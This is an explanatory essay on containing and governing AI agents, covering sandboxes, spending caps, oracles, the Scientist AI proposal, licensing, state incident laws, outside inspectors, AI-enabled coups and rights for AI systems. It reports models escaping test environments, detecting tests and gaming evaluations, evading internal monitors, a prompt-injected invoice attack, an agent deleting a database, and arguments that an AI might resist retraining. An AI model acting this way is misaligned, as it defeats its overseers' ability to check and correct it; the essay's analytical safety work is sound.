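| Least privilege | The agent has its own login, which opens only the invoice mailbox and pays only suppliers on a fixed list | Leaks of other email, and payments to strangers | A person deals with every new supplier, perhaps three invoices a day |
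| Spending and rate caps | The agent can spend at most £10,000 and send at most 100 emails a day | An empty account, and thousands of emails from an agent stuck in a loop | Month-end bills of £60,000 take six days to pay |
| Reversible actions | Payments wait until the next morning, and the system keeps old versions of files | Permanent loss from any mistake that someone notices overnight | Urgent payments arrive late |
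| Separating recommending from executing | The agent lists the payments, and a person or a simple program makes them | Payments on the agent's word alone | Half an hour of someone's day, or a program that rejects some good invoices |

A sandbox is a closed computing environment in which a system can act without affecting anything outside it. The sandbox in the table has two openings, because an agent in a completely closed one could not pay anyone. A closed sandbox is still ideal for testing, since the wholesaler could fill it with last year's invoices and an imitation bank and count the agent's mistakes before any of them cost money.

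A spending cap limits the company's loss to roughly the daily limit multiplied by the number of days before someone notices. With a limit of £10,000 a day, the company could lose £50,000 over five working days if the manager reads the bank statement once a week, but only £10,000 if she reads it every day. Caps are much less useful for protecting secrets, since one email can leak the whole customer list.

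Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice with hidden instructions to pay £9,500 into a new account and forward the customer list. The spending cap allows the payment, and the overnight delay stops it only if someone checks it. Least privilege (giving a system only the access its task needs) stops both parts of the attack, because the new account isn't on the list of approved payees and the agent can't open the customer file. PocketOS lacked this protection when an agent deleted its database.

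Separating recommendation from execution works best if whatever executes the payments has its own information. For example, a small program could pay an invoice only if the supplier, amount and order number match the company's records. It never reads the email, so the fraudster's instructions can't influence it. It would also reject a legitimate invoice with an unexpected delivery charge, and a person would have to review it.

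### Why barriers need good aims behind them

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called restrictions of this kind capability control and distinguished them from motivation selection, which means giving a system aims that people can live with. He recommended capability control only as a supplement. A more capable system is more likely to find a way past a barrier, and people will want to lift a barrier that makes the system less useful. A system with good aims would still be safe without the barrier. But developers can't rely on good aims alone, because they need a safe place to test whether a system has them.

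Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, explain why even a test can be dangerous. They imagine a system as capable as one of the smartest humans that plays *Super Mario Brothers* for the highest possible score. Human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game. The system could use such a bug to set its score to 2,147,483,647, the largest number the game can store. It might then find a similar flaw in the software running the game and reach the computer underneath, where an even higher score is possible. By then, without any hostile aim, it could be running on a server with an internet connection.

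A developer therefore has to contain the system before knowing whether it needs containing. Babcock and colleagues want a container to block every unintended connection, keep records that the system can't alter, and restore the hardware completely after each test. They also want tripwires, automatic checks that shut the system down if it does something it shouldn't. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) points out that a system with full control of its own hardware could remove its tripwires. Barriers inside the container can keep the system from reaching the tripwires or learning what they are.

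Developers can't rely on any one barrier. Babcock and colleagues noted that security researchers were still finding flaws in both sandboxes and virtual machines, which are simulated computers inside a real one. Even if a computer is disconnected from every network, staff may reconnect it to get round a technical problem. They propose putting several barriers one behind another and watching for any attempt to break through. If a system has to get past three barriers, and monitoring detects each breach 70 per cent of the time, all three breaches go undetected in only 2.7 per cent of cases. This assumes that detections are independent and that the response is quick enough. An agent that gets through all three in a few seconds will be out before a person has read the first alarm, so the monitoring must be able to stop it automatically.

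Babcock and colleagues also sort containment by how much it burdens developers. Light measures take about as much effort as using a software library, medium ones noticeably reduce performance or slow development, and heavy ones severely limit the system's usefulness. In 2016 they thought research needed only light measures, but these would probably not be enough for systems able to improve themselves. Competition makes heavy measures hard to sustain, since a company that accepts them may fall behind one that doesn't.

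Test results from inside a container can also be misleading, even if the container fully protects the outside world. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

In July and August 2026, reports emerged that models under test had acted outside their test environments and reached other organisations' systems. Developers should therefore plan for a barrier failing, even in a test. A model under test should have no more access or dangerous ability than the test requires, and someone should be able to stop it from outside the environment. Other organisations also need limits on their own systems, because they can't count on a developer's barriers.

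### Whether containment is mathematically impossible

Some people argue that no amount of engineering could make containment reliable. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. Their proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of working out whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. This is easy for many programs, but if a program searches for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture and stops only if it finds one, predicting whether it stops means settling the conjecture. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single method works for every program.

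The proof shows that a perfect harm checker would be such a method:

1. Suppose there is a checker that can examine any program and its input, always finishes, and always determines correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Choose any program, T, and ask whether it will ever finish.
3. Write a new program that first runs T, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful.
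4. If T finishes, the new program goes on to cause harm. If T runs forever, it never reaches the harmful part.
5. Give the new program to the checker without running it. If the checker finds it harmful, T finishes. If the checker finds it harmless, T runs forever.
6. The checker could therefore solve the halting problem for every program. Since that is impossible, the checker can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent system could run any program, on inputs as complicated as the state of the world. Checking the system would mean checking every program it might run, so they conclude that nobody can compute a solution to the containment problem.

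The proof is correct, but it establishes much less than the paper's title suggests, because people rarely need to judge every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, compares judging programs to proving mathematical statements. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet anyone can learn a proof of Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, engineers prove things about particular programs, and they can write programs in ways that make this easier.

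One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples now supports this reply. They discuss busy beavers, very simple machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general method can identify them all, and in 2021 the best known machine with five internal states, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, was only a candidate. In 2024 an online collaboration produced a computer-checked proof that no five-state machine does better. This settled the five-state case, although the general problem remains unsolvable.

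A developer can also decline to run a program. Alfonseca and colleagues count a system as containable only if the control method blocks it when it would do harm and allows it otherwise. A cautious checker that blocked everything it was unsure about would sometimes refuse harmless programs, but it could prevent harm without being able to judge every case. The theorem rules out a checker that never blocks a harmless program and never allows a harmful one, which is a much higher standard than most safety measures have to meet.

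Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate checks are possible, with an error rate that may be very small but is never zero. They doubt that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, could handle a superintelligent system, because it works only for restricted kinds of programs and inputs. CSER replies that designers could build a system that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that even very capable systems don't need to run them. It concedes that a system's effects may be very hard to predict in practice.

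That practical difficulty matters more than the theorem. It is usually more realistic to verify the barrier than the agent behind it. Nobody can prove that every email from the wholesaler's agent will have good effects on its reader, for reasons that have little to do with Turing's result. But an engineer may well be able to prove that the payment program never sends more than £10,000 a day, because that program is short and its job is simple.

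### Oracles

If an agent is dangerous because of what it does, a designer might instead build a system that only answers questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined this idea in *Thinking inside the box* and called such a system an oracle AI. An oracle is easier to contain than an agent because it can be useful without a payment login or internet connection. In *Human Compatible*, Russell wrote that if superintelligence were only ten years away, he would recommend building an oracle with no internet access and tightly limited answers rather than a general agent.

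People can also check some answers much more easily than they can find them. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 and 97 do. An oracle could be very useful for problems like this even if nobody trusted it. But if it gave wrong advice about whether two companies should merge, people might not find out until it was too late. Bostrom suggested building several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only if all the oracles agreed. This would help against independent errors, but not against errors the oracles shared.

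An oracle can still affect the world through the people who read its answers. Babcock and colleagues describe an experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who writes about AI risk, played an AI in a box and persuaded people playing its guards to let him out, although they had a financial incentive to refuse. Others repeated the result. These were informal role-playing games, so they are weak evidence of how often real guards would give in, but they show that a text conversation can persuade someone who has promised to refuse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human writing in experiments.

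A stricter design allows only yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers, which leaves little room for persuasion but makes the oracle much less useful. The protection weakens as people ask more questions, because 20 yes-or-no answers can specify any one of about a million messages. A single wrong "yes" can also be disastrous, for example when the question is whether a drug is safe.

Training an oracle to be accurate doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose someone asks a widely trusted oracle whether a bank will fail this month, and the answer becomes public. If the oracle says yes, customers withdraw their money and the bank fails. If it says no, they stay calm and the bank survives. Either answer would be accurate, so accuracy doesn't determine which one the oracle should give. It would decide the bank's fate just by answering a question.

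Armstrong (2013) concludes that oracles are "not particularly safe", because people remain open to manipulation or may come to depend on them. But he considers them strictly safer than general AI systems, and people can add further precautions. Oracles do seem safer when it comes to accidents and attempts to escape, but a criminal could still use one to get answers. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. Developers therefore also have to restrict who can use a powerful oracle and what it will answer.

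### The Scientist AI

Much of the worry about oracles is that they might have aims of their own and choose answers that promote them. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system with no such aims, called a Scientist AI. They argue that an AI system can be dangerous in the way rogue agents would be only if it has intelligence, the ability to act in the world and a drive to pursue goals. The Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, have very little ability to act and, if the design worked, have no goals.

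It has two parts. The *world model* produces theories that could explain the available observations and gives each one a weight. A theory gets more weight if it fits the observations better and if it is shorter, with the weight halving for every extra bit needed to write it down. The *inference machine* uses these theories to answer questions with probabilities. In principle, it works out the probability of an answer under each theory and takes the weighted average:

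P(answer | question) = Σ P(theory | observations) × P(answer | question, theory)

Suppose a coding agent tries to delete a storage volume. On one theory, the volume holds only test data, and the chance of serious harm is 1 per cent. On another, it also holds customers' live data, and the chance is 95 per cent. Both theories fit the observations equally well, but the second takes one more bit to describe, so the first gets a weight of two-thirds and the second one-third. The weighted average is about 32 per cent. A system that used only the more likely theory would report 1 per cent and let the deletion go ahead, which is much the same mistake the agent at PocketOS made.

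The Scientist AI also treats a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, not as a fact. Language models learn partly by imitating what people write, which includes lies and mistakes. Bengio and colleagues want a system that estimates what is true and can explain why somebody would say otherwise. For cases like the bank, they suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence, so that the question has one right answer. But that answer could be wrong about the real world once people had read it, so an adviser to the bank's regulator might find it less useful.

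They also propose using the system as a guardrail on agents. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that each proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was above a set limit. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule this out, because the guardrail gives probabilities and can refuse doubtful cases. Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it guards, since otherwise the agent might find harmful actions that the guardrail failed to recognise.

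If the wholesaler's guardrail allowed any payment with less than a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, and every payment came just under that limit, the company could expect nearly 150 harmful payments over 250 working days. That rate might be tolerable for small overpayments, but not for leaks of customer data. People would have to set different limits for different kinds of harm and explain to the system what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues propose that the system consider every plausible reading of a safety rule, so that it could block an action that was dangerous under only some of them. This is safer than relying on one reading, but it would probably block more harmless actions too.

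Nobody had built the full system when Bengio and colleagues published the proposal. Researchers had tried the necessary methods only in narrow fields, with theories short enough for small networks to produce. The plan was to adapt an existing language model as a guardrail in the short term, and later to train a new system from scratch. Bengio has since founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on the design.

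Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power would make a Scientist AI more accurate and therefore safer, whereas it tends to make agents more dangerous. Their mathematical argument assumes that computing power grows without limit. It doesn't establish how accurate the system would be with the computing power a company can afford, or whether its world model would include the right theory. A guardrail only somewhat better than today's classifiers would still be worth having, and that is a much easier goal than proving a superintelligent system safe.

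### Whether tools would stay tools

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early case for AI that advises without acting. He pointed out that Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, but the driver can ignore it. The program has no goal that tricking the driver would serve. If designers can separate working out the best action from carrying it out, they can always leave out the second step. Karnofsky called such a system a tool and expected advanced AI to work this way by default.

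In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen replies that people would not leave the second step out for long. Someone who wants to get somewhere would rather have a car that drives there than good directions. Branwen also argues that as machines improve, human checking takes up a larger share of the total time, so a company gains more by dropping it. If a model takes nine minutes over a task and a person takes one minute to approve the result, removing the approval saves 10 per cent of the time. If a new model is ten times as fast, the task takes 0.9 minutes and the approval still takes one, so removing it saves more than half.

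Many Claude Code users have switched off their permission prompts, which suggests that this part of the argument has held up well. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. Branwen concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow this change. Where a mistake could kill someone or lead to the loss of a professional licence, people may go on paying for advice that a human has to act on.

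Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose what to study next, how long to think or which experiment to run will learn more than one that passively receives data. For instance, a drug trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear often needs far fewer patients than one of fixed size. Branwen adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so with enough experience the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool.

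This argument is less damaging to tools than it seems, because Branwen counts very different things as actions. A model that chooses which paragraph of a document to reread is acting in this sense, but it doesn't need a payment login. Designers can let a system control its own calculations without giving it any authority outside them. Experiments are a harder case, because someone or something has to carry them out. Bengio and colleagues think that a Scientist AI could design good experiments from its probabilities alone, leaving people to decide whether to run them. That would be slower than a laboratory run by an agent, and a company racing its competitors may not accept the delay.

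An AI that only answers questions might still honestly recommend that it be allowed to act. *Tools want to become agents* considers a tool asked for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. If the wholesaler asked a very capable AI adviser how to pay invoices faster, the AI could truthfully answer that the company should give it the payment login, even if it had no desire for power.

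The wholesaler would not even need the adviser's suggestion. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next, carrying out the answer with ordinary software and feeding back the result. They propose a second Scientist AI to block dangerous requests, but someone who controls the computers could leave it out. They accept that solving this would require laws and international agreements as well as technical measures.

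## Bans, licences and outside inspection of developers

A company that builds a sandbox or a guardrail can also remove it. Competition gives it a reason to, and as Catalini and colleagues argued, it bears only part of the harm an unchecked agent causes. Many authors therefore want some checks that the developer does not control. A government could ban a kind of system, license only developers that meet certain conditions, or require developers to admit inspectors, who may have the power to publish their findings but not to stop anything.

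Some developers agree. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. He also believes in a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and reports that those employers then become much more interested in it. Such copying is plausible for practices that cost little and help with hiring, but less likely for delays. Amodei says that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he considers this very substantial, given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that does this repeatedly will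 fall behind unless its rivals do the same.

### What would trigger a ban or a licence

Proposals for outside limits differ most in what would trigger them. Mitchell and colleagues want nobody to build fully autonomous agents, and recommend semi-autonomous ones, over which people keep some control. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Michael Cohen and colleagues propose banning agents that plan far ahead and are too capable to test safely. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) asks governments to agree internationally on limits that no AI developer may cross. A statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposes letting development continue with testing, inspection and limits on its pace.

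| Proposal | What triggers it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | A design that lets an agent write and run code beyond set limits | Not specified |
| Cohen and colleagues | An agent that plans over a long period and is capable enough to make tests unreliable | Governments, partly by controlling the resources needed to build it |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Crossing a line that governments have yet to choose | Governments, under an international agreement |
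| Superintelligence statement | Work towards AI that surpasses people at essentially all mental tasks | Not specified |
| Amodei | Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) or using it inside the company | The US government, with licensed testers and evaluators inside companies |

Cohen and colleagues argue that governments should forbid very capable agents because no test could justify licensing them. They reason that if such an agent has a goal its developers would not allow and can tell it is being tested, it does best to behave well during the test, so the developers learn nothing from the result. If the test is realistic enough to fool the agent, it may give the agent a real opportunity to do harm.

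Developers may be able to avoid this dilemma. A good enough sandbox could fool an agent without giving it any real power, and researchers may learn to detect hidden aims by examining a model's internal workings. The argument also depends on the agent having such aims, which Thorstad and others dispute. Still, it is a good reason not to make a ban depend only on bad test results. Regulators would then have to judge in advance which systems were too capable, using indirect signs such as the computing power used to train them.

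The *Global Call* asks for "clear and verifiable red lines" but doesn't name any. That makes it easier to sign but leaves the hardest work, choosing the lines, to governments. A rule that no AI system may launch a nuclear weapon is fairly easy to verify, at least if a government lets inspectors examine its launch systems. A rule that no system may deceive its overseers is much harder to verify, because successful deception leaves no obvious evidence. The *Global Call* set a deadline of the end of 2026. A month before that deadline, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still calling for a global pact on human control of AI, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

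The superintelligence statement calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Nobody can be sure before a training run whether it will produce a superintelligent system, so a government would have to ban something measurable, such as runs above a certain size. Scientific agreement would also be very hard to reach, since researchers disagree even on how the extreme risks arise. Supporters may see that difficulty as an advantage because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence.

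VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold. This proposal falls between a ban and a licence. It would let AI advance in steps, but it needs a measure of intelligence that both companies and governments accept.

### Amodei's plan

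Under Amodei's plan, a company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), the government could block training and internal use as well as releases, under a defined procedure meant to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Internal use matters because a model may do research for its developer for months before any customer sees it, and might help to build its successor before a check on releases applied.

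The speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. It could take the form of a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a much more capable new model could not be used to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. If a company produced such a model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would leave 106 days to use the newest model for this work, and a 90-day wait would leave 30. Older models could keep doing the work during the wait, so progress would slow by less than the share of days lost. A company could also avoid the wait by making several small improvements, none large enough to trigger it. Amodei's last principle, that the law should moderate the pace of the whole industry, might close this loophole, but only if regulators can measure that pace.

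Amodei thinks a complete halt would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Stanton reports that Amodei wants to combine domestic rules with strict controls on chip exports to China and better protection against model theft. Amodei also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Much of his disagreement with Cohen and colleagues is therefore about evidence, since his plan relies heavily on tests and they argue that tests of the most dangerous agents would be worthless or unsafe.

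### Whom the rules would favour

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped the rules for its own benefit. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that large companies can afford the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, while the makers of many small custom models can't. A fixed cost does take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If compliance cost £10 million a year, a company with £10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on compliance, and one with £20 million would spend half.

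Regulators could exempt small companies, but the exemption would have to keep working as computing gets cheaper. In October 2026 Sacks criticised a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for treating every model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his warning that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. If computing became 30 per cent cheaper each year, a training run that costs $50 million now would cost about $8 million in five years, so a fixed threshold would cover smaller and smaller companies. Raising the threshold as technology improves would avoid this, but it could exempt models that are no longer among the largest and are still dangerous. Safety advocates worry particularly about models that anyone can download and alter.

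In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026), the columnist Timothy Carney argues that big companies don't need to capture these rules because the companies write the rules themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects instead to letting the industry police itself. He agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning it. Amodei himself says that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone. A company's interest in a rule is a good reason for someone else to write the details, especially the thresholds and exemptions, though it doesn't show that the rule is bad.

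Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause, to government approval. Liability makes a company take account of harm to others without requiring officials to predict which models are dangerous. But it works poorly for the worst disasters. If a company worth £10 billion causes £100 billion of damage, it can pay at most a tenth, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Liability is therefore a good complement to limits set in advance, and it may be enough for ordinary errors such as a mistaken refund.

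### What the law requires so far

Federal oversight of American developers relies mostly on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

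State laws require more disclosure. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. Both require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents".

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for most reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
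| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives most reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. Under SB 53, whose text is the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, four kinds of event count:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this results in death or bodily injury;
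- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack carried out without human supervision, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. New York uses very similar definitions.

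These thresholds are high. A deletion like the one at PocketOS would not count, because nobody was hurt and the loss was far too small. Blackmail in a test built to provoke it would not count either. If a model breaks out of a test environment and enters another organisation's computers without injuring anyone, the developer may have to report it only if the model deceived the developer to do so and the behaviour showed a greater catastrophic risk. This spares officials many minor reports, but they may not hear about many of the near misses that would help them prevent a disaster.

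California also requires large developers to send the state a quarterly assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. New York is setting up an office, funded by fees on developers, to enforce its law, the RAISE Act. But the final version of that act omits the outside audits that earlier drafts required, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Neither state's law requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model.

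The federal government has kept some models off the market. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare calls this a "De Facto AI Model Licensing System" in its title. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

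These events show that a government can act within days without a new law, but not that it acts well. Without published criteria, a developer can't know what would make a model acceptable, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are responding to danger or favouring one company over another. The defined procedure in Amodei's plan would help with both problems, whatever one thinks of the rest of it.

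### Inspectors inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

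Earlier work at OpenAI suggests that such access can reveal gaps that an outsider would struggle to find from public documents alone. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) when the testing began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models.

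Redactions are sometimes necessary, because a report that explains exactly how to evade monitoring could help an attacker. They also let a company hide an embarrassing finding by calling it confidential. Giving a regulator the full text would let someone outside the company judge whether each cut was justified. Delays in publishing matter more as development speeds up, because a report on a model the company has already replaced can do little to change how people use it.

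Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners represent a public authority that can order changes, and banks can't turn them away. METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company agreed to have them. Amodei's plan would deal with the problem of access by requiring every frontier company to admit evaluators. The evaluators would also need secure funding and the freedom to criticise a company without losing future work.

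### Supervising agents after approval

Most organisations that use agents did not build them, so inspecting the developer is not enough. Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain in which a developer trains a model, one or more other firms adapt it, and a bank or similar business uses it. The developer knows some of the model's weaknesses but not how the bank will use it, and the bank may never hear about those weaknesses. Some risks arise only from how the parts interact, so perhaps none of the firms knows of them in advance.

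This makes it hard to assign blame. Financial regulators usually hold a firm's managers responsible, but an agent may do something that no manager expected. Reed and colleagues would keep the bank primarily responsible but also assign duties along the supply chain, according to what each firm knows, controls and could have prevented. A developer that has seen its model invent account numbers, for example, should have to tell the bank.

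They also want regulation to become active instead of reactive. Britain certifies driverless cars through something like a driving test, which suits a system with one job. A general-purpose agent is harder to certify because people can adapt it to new tasks, and its behaviour may drift as it interacts with others. Active supervision of an agent in a bank could mean that the regulator receives the agent's records as it works, sends it made-up complaints to test its responses, and can suspend it if its errors exceed a set level.

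Such supervision would be expensive. The regulator might need AI to read the records, and that AI could miss the same problems as the agents it checks, which is a risk in any AI review. A regulator with a live connection to every bank's agent would also be an attractive target for hackers. Regulators could start with large payments and leave routine correspondence to later reviews.

### Control in too few hands

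All these measures give some people more control over AI systems, and those people may themselves be dangerous. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power over a country. Such a group normally needs other people, including soldiers to carry out orders and officials to keep the state running, and any of them might refuse or warn the public. If AI systems could do their work, the group would need far fewer people.

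If each person involved in a plot has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it, independently of the others, a plot that needs 200 people has less than a 2 per cent chance of staying secret. If AI systems replace all but ten of them, that chance rises to about 82 per cent. Real people influence each other, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show how much protection a society gets when a plot needs many helpers.

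Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state might openly have military AI systems built to obey one person instead of the law. Someone at an AI company might train a secret loyalty into a model that governments and other companies then adopt, and the model might pass the loyalty on to successors it helped build. Or a few people might keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, break into computers or develop weapons.

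The risk that controls will make power easier to abuse is a serious objection to some of the arguments for them. A fully corrigible system would serve a tyrant as readily as a decent owner. If only three companies can get a licence, there are fewer places where an accident can happen, but also fewer people who could resist if one of those companies, or the government that licenses them, abused its position. An agency that can keep a model off the market may also be able to use it while everyone else goes without. The events of June 2026 don't show that American officials intended this, but secrecy about the framework makes such misuse harder to rule out.

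Davidson and colleagues want people to keep control of AI but to divide that control. They recommend rules against using AI for coups, including a requirement that military systems follow the law and refuse illegal orders. They say developers should check their models for secret loyalties and protect the models against tampering by senior staff as well as outsiders. Companies should also publish how they intend their models to behave, disclose what the models can do and how the companies use their computing power, and share strong capabilities with several independent groups. A legislature or court with its own capable AI would be better able to scrutinise a president who also had it.

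Some of these remedies are much easier to carry out than others. Requiring several people to approve changes to a military system is an ordinary security measure that a government can impose. Detecting a secret loyalty is harder, because a model could behave normally until it received a particular signal. The testing problem that Cohen and colleagues describe would apply here too. Sharing strong capabilities increases the number of people who might misuse or leak them, and the best compromise probably depends on the capability. Many institutions should have a system that can audit government spending, but very few should have one that can design a virus, and those few should answer to someone outside their organisation.

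### Rights for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein question whether control is the right approach. They argue that the law gives a capable AI system with its own goals a reason to fight humans, because its owner may delete or retrain it at any time and it has no lawful way to protect those goals. They propose letting such systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages.

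Their argument uses game theory. The payoffs below are illustrative and list the people's payoff first. For people, attacking means permanently disabling the AI, and for the AI it means permanently disempowering people.

| | The AI keeps the peace | The AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

People and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the AI doesn't attack, people get 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, people get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. The AI faces the same choice, so both attack and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 if neither had attacked.

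Contracts and property change this by making trade possible. Suppose trade gives each side an extra 0.3 a year for as long as the peace lasts, and each side values every year at 90 per cent of the one before. The trade is then worth 3 in total, which raises the value of keeping the peace to 6, more than the 5 from attacking. Salib and Goldstein think a bare right not to be deleted would do much less to keep the peace, because people would gain little from respecting it and the AI would have little reason to trust them.

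Trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because either side still does best to attack if it expects an attack. As the AI becomes more capable, trade has to be worth more to keep it peaceful. If a successful attack would bring the AI 50 instead of 5, trade would have to be worth more than 4.7 a year. Comparative advantage is the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. It explains why a very capable AI might still buy things from people, but not why buying would be worth more to the AI than taking their land, power stations and computers, if it could do so safely.

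Courts would also have to enforce the contracts. They can seize a company's assets, but an AI system might have copies in several countries, and it isn't clear which copy owes the money or whether any of them would care about a penalty. A company might try to escape liability by having an AI system with few assets of its own sign its riskiest contracts. Rights also wouldn't prevent honest errors or hijacking. An agent that deletes a database because it misunderstood the task isn't weighing the gains from peace against those from war.

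The proposal also conflicts with people's ability to correct AI systems. If an AI system owned property and could sue, its developer might need its consent to retrain it, even if its values were faulty. The system could lawfully save money, hire people and pay for political campaigns, so people might lose much of their influence without any attack. Salib and Goldstein could answer that a system determined to gain power is less dangerous if it can do so through honest work than if it can only rebel. That argument is reasonable for systems people can no longer control, but granting these rights to systems they can still switch off and retrain would mean giving up part of that control early. A government that later changed its mind might have to argue in court against the systems whose rights it wanted to withdraw.
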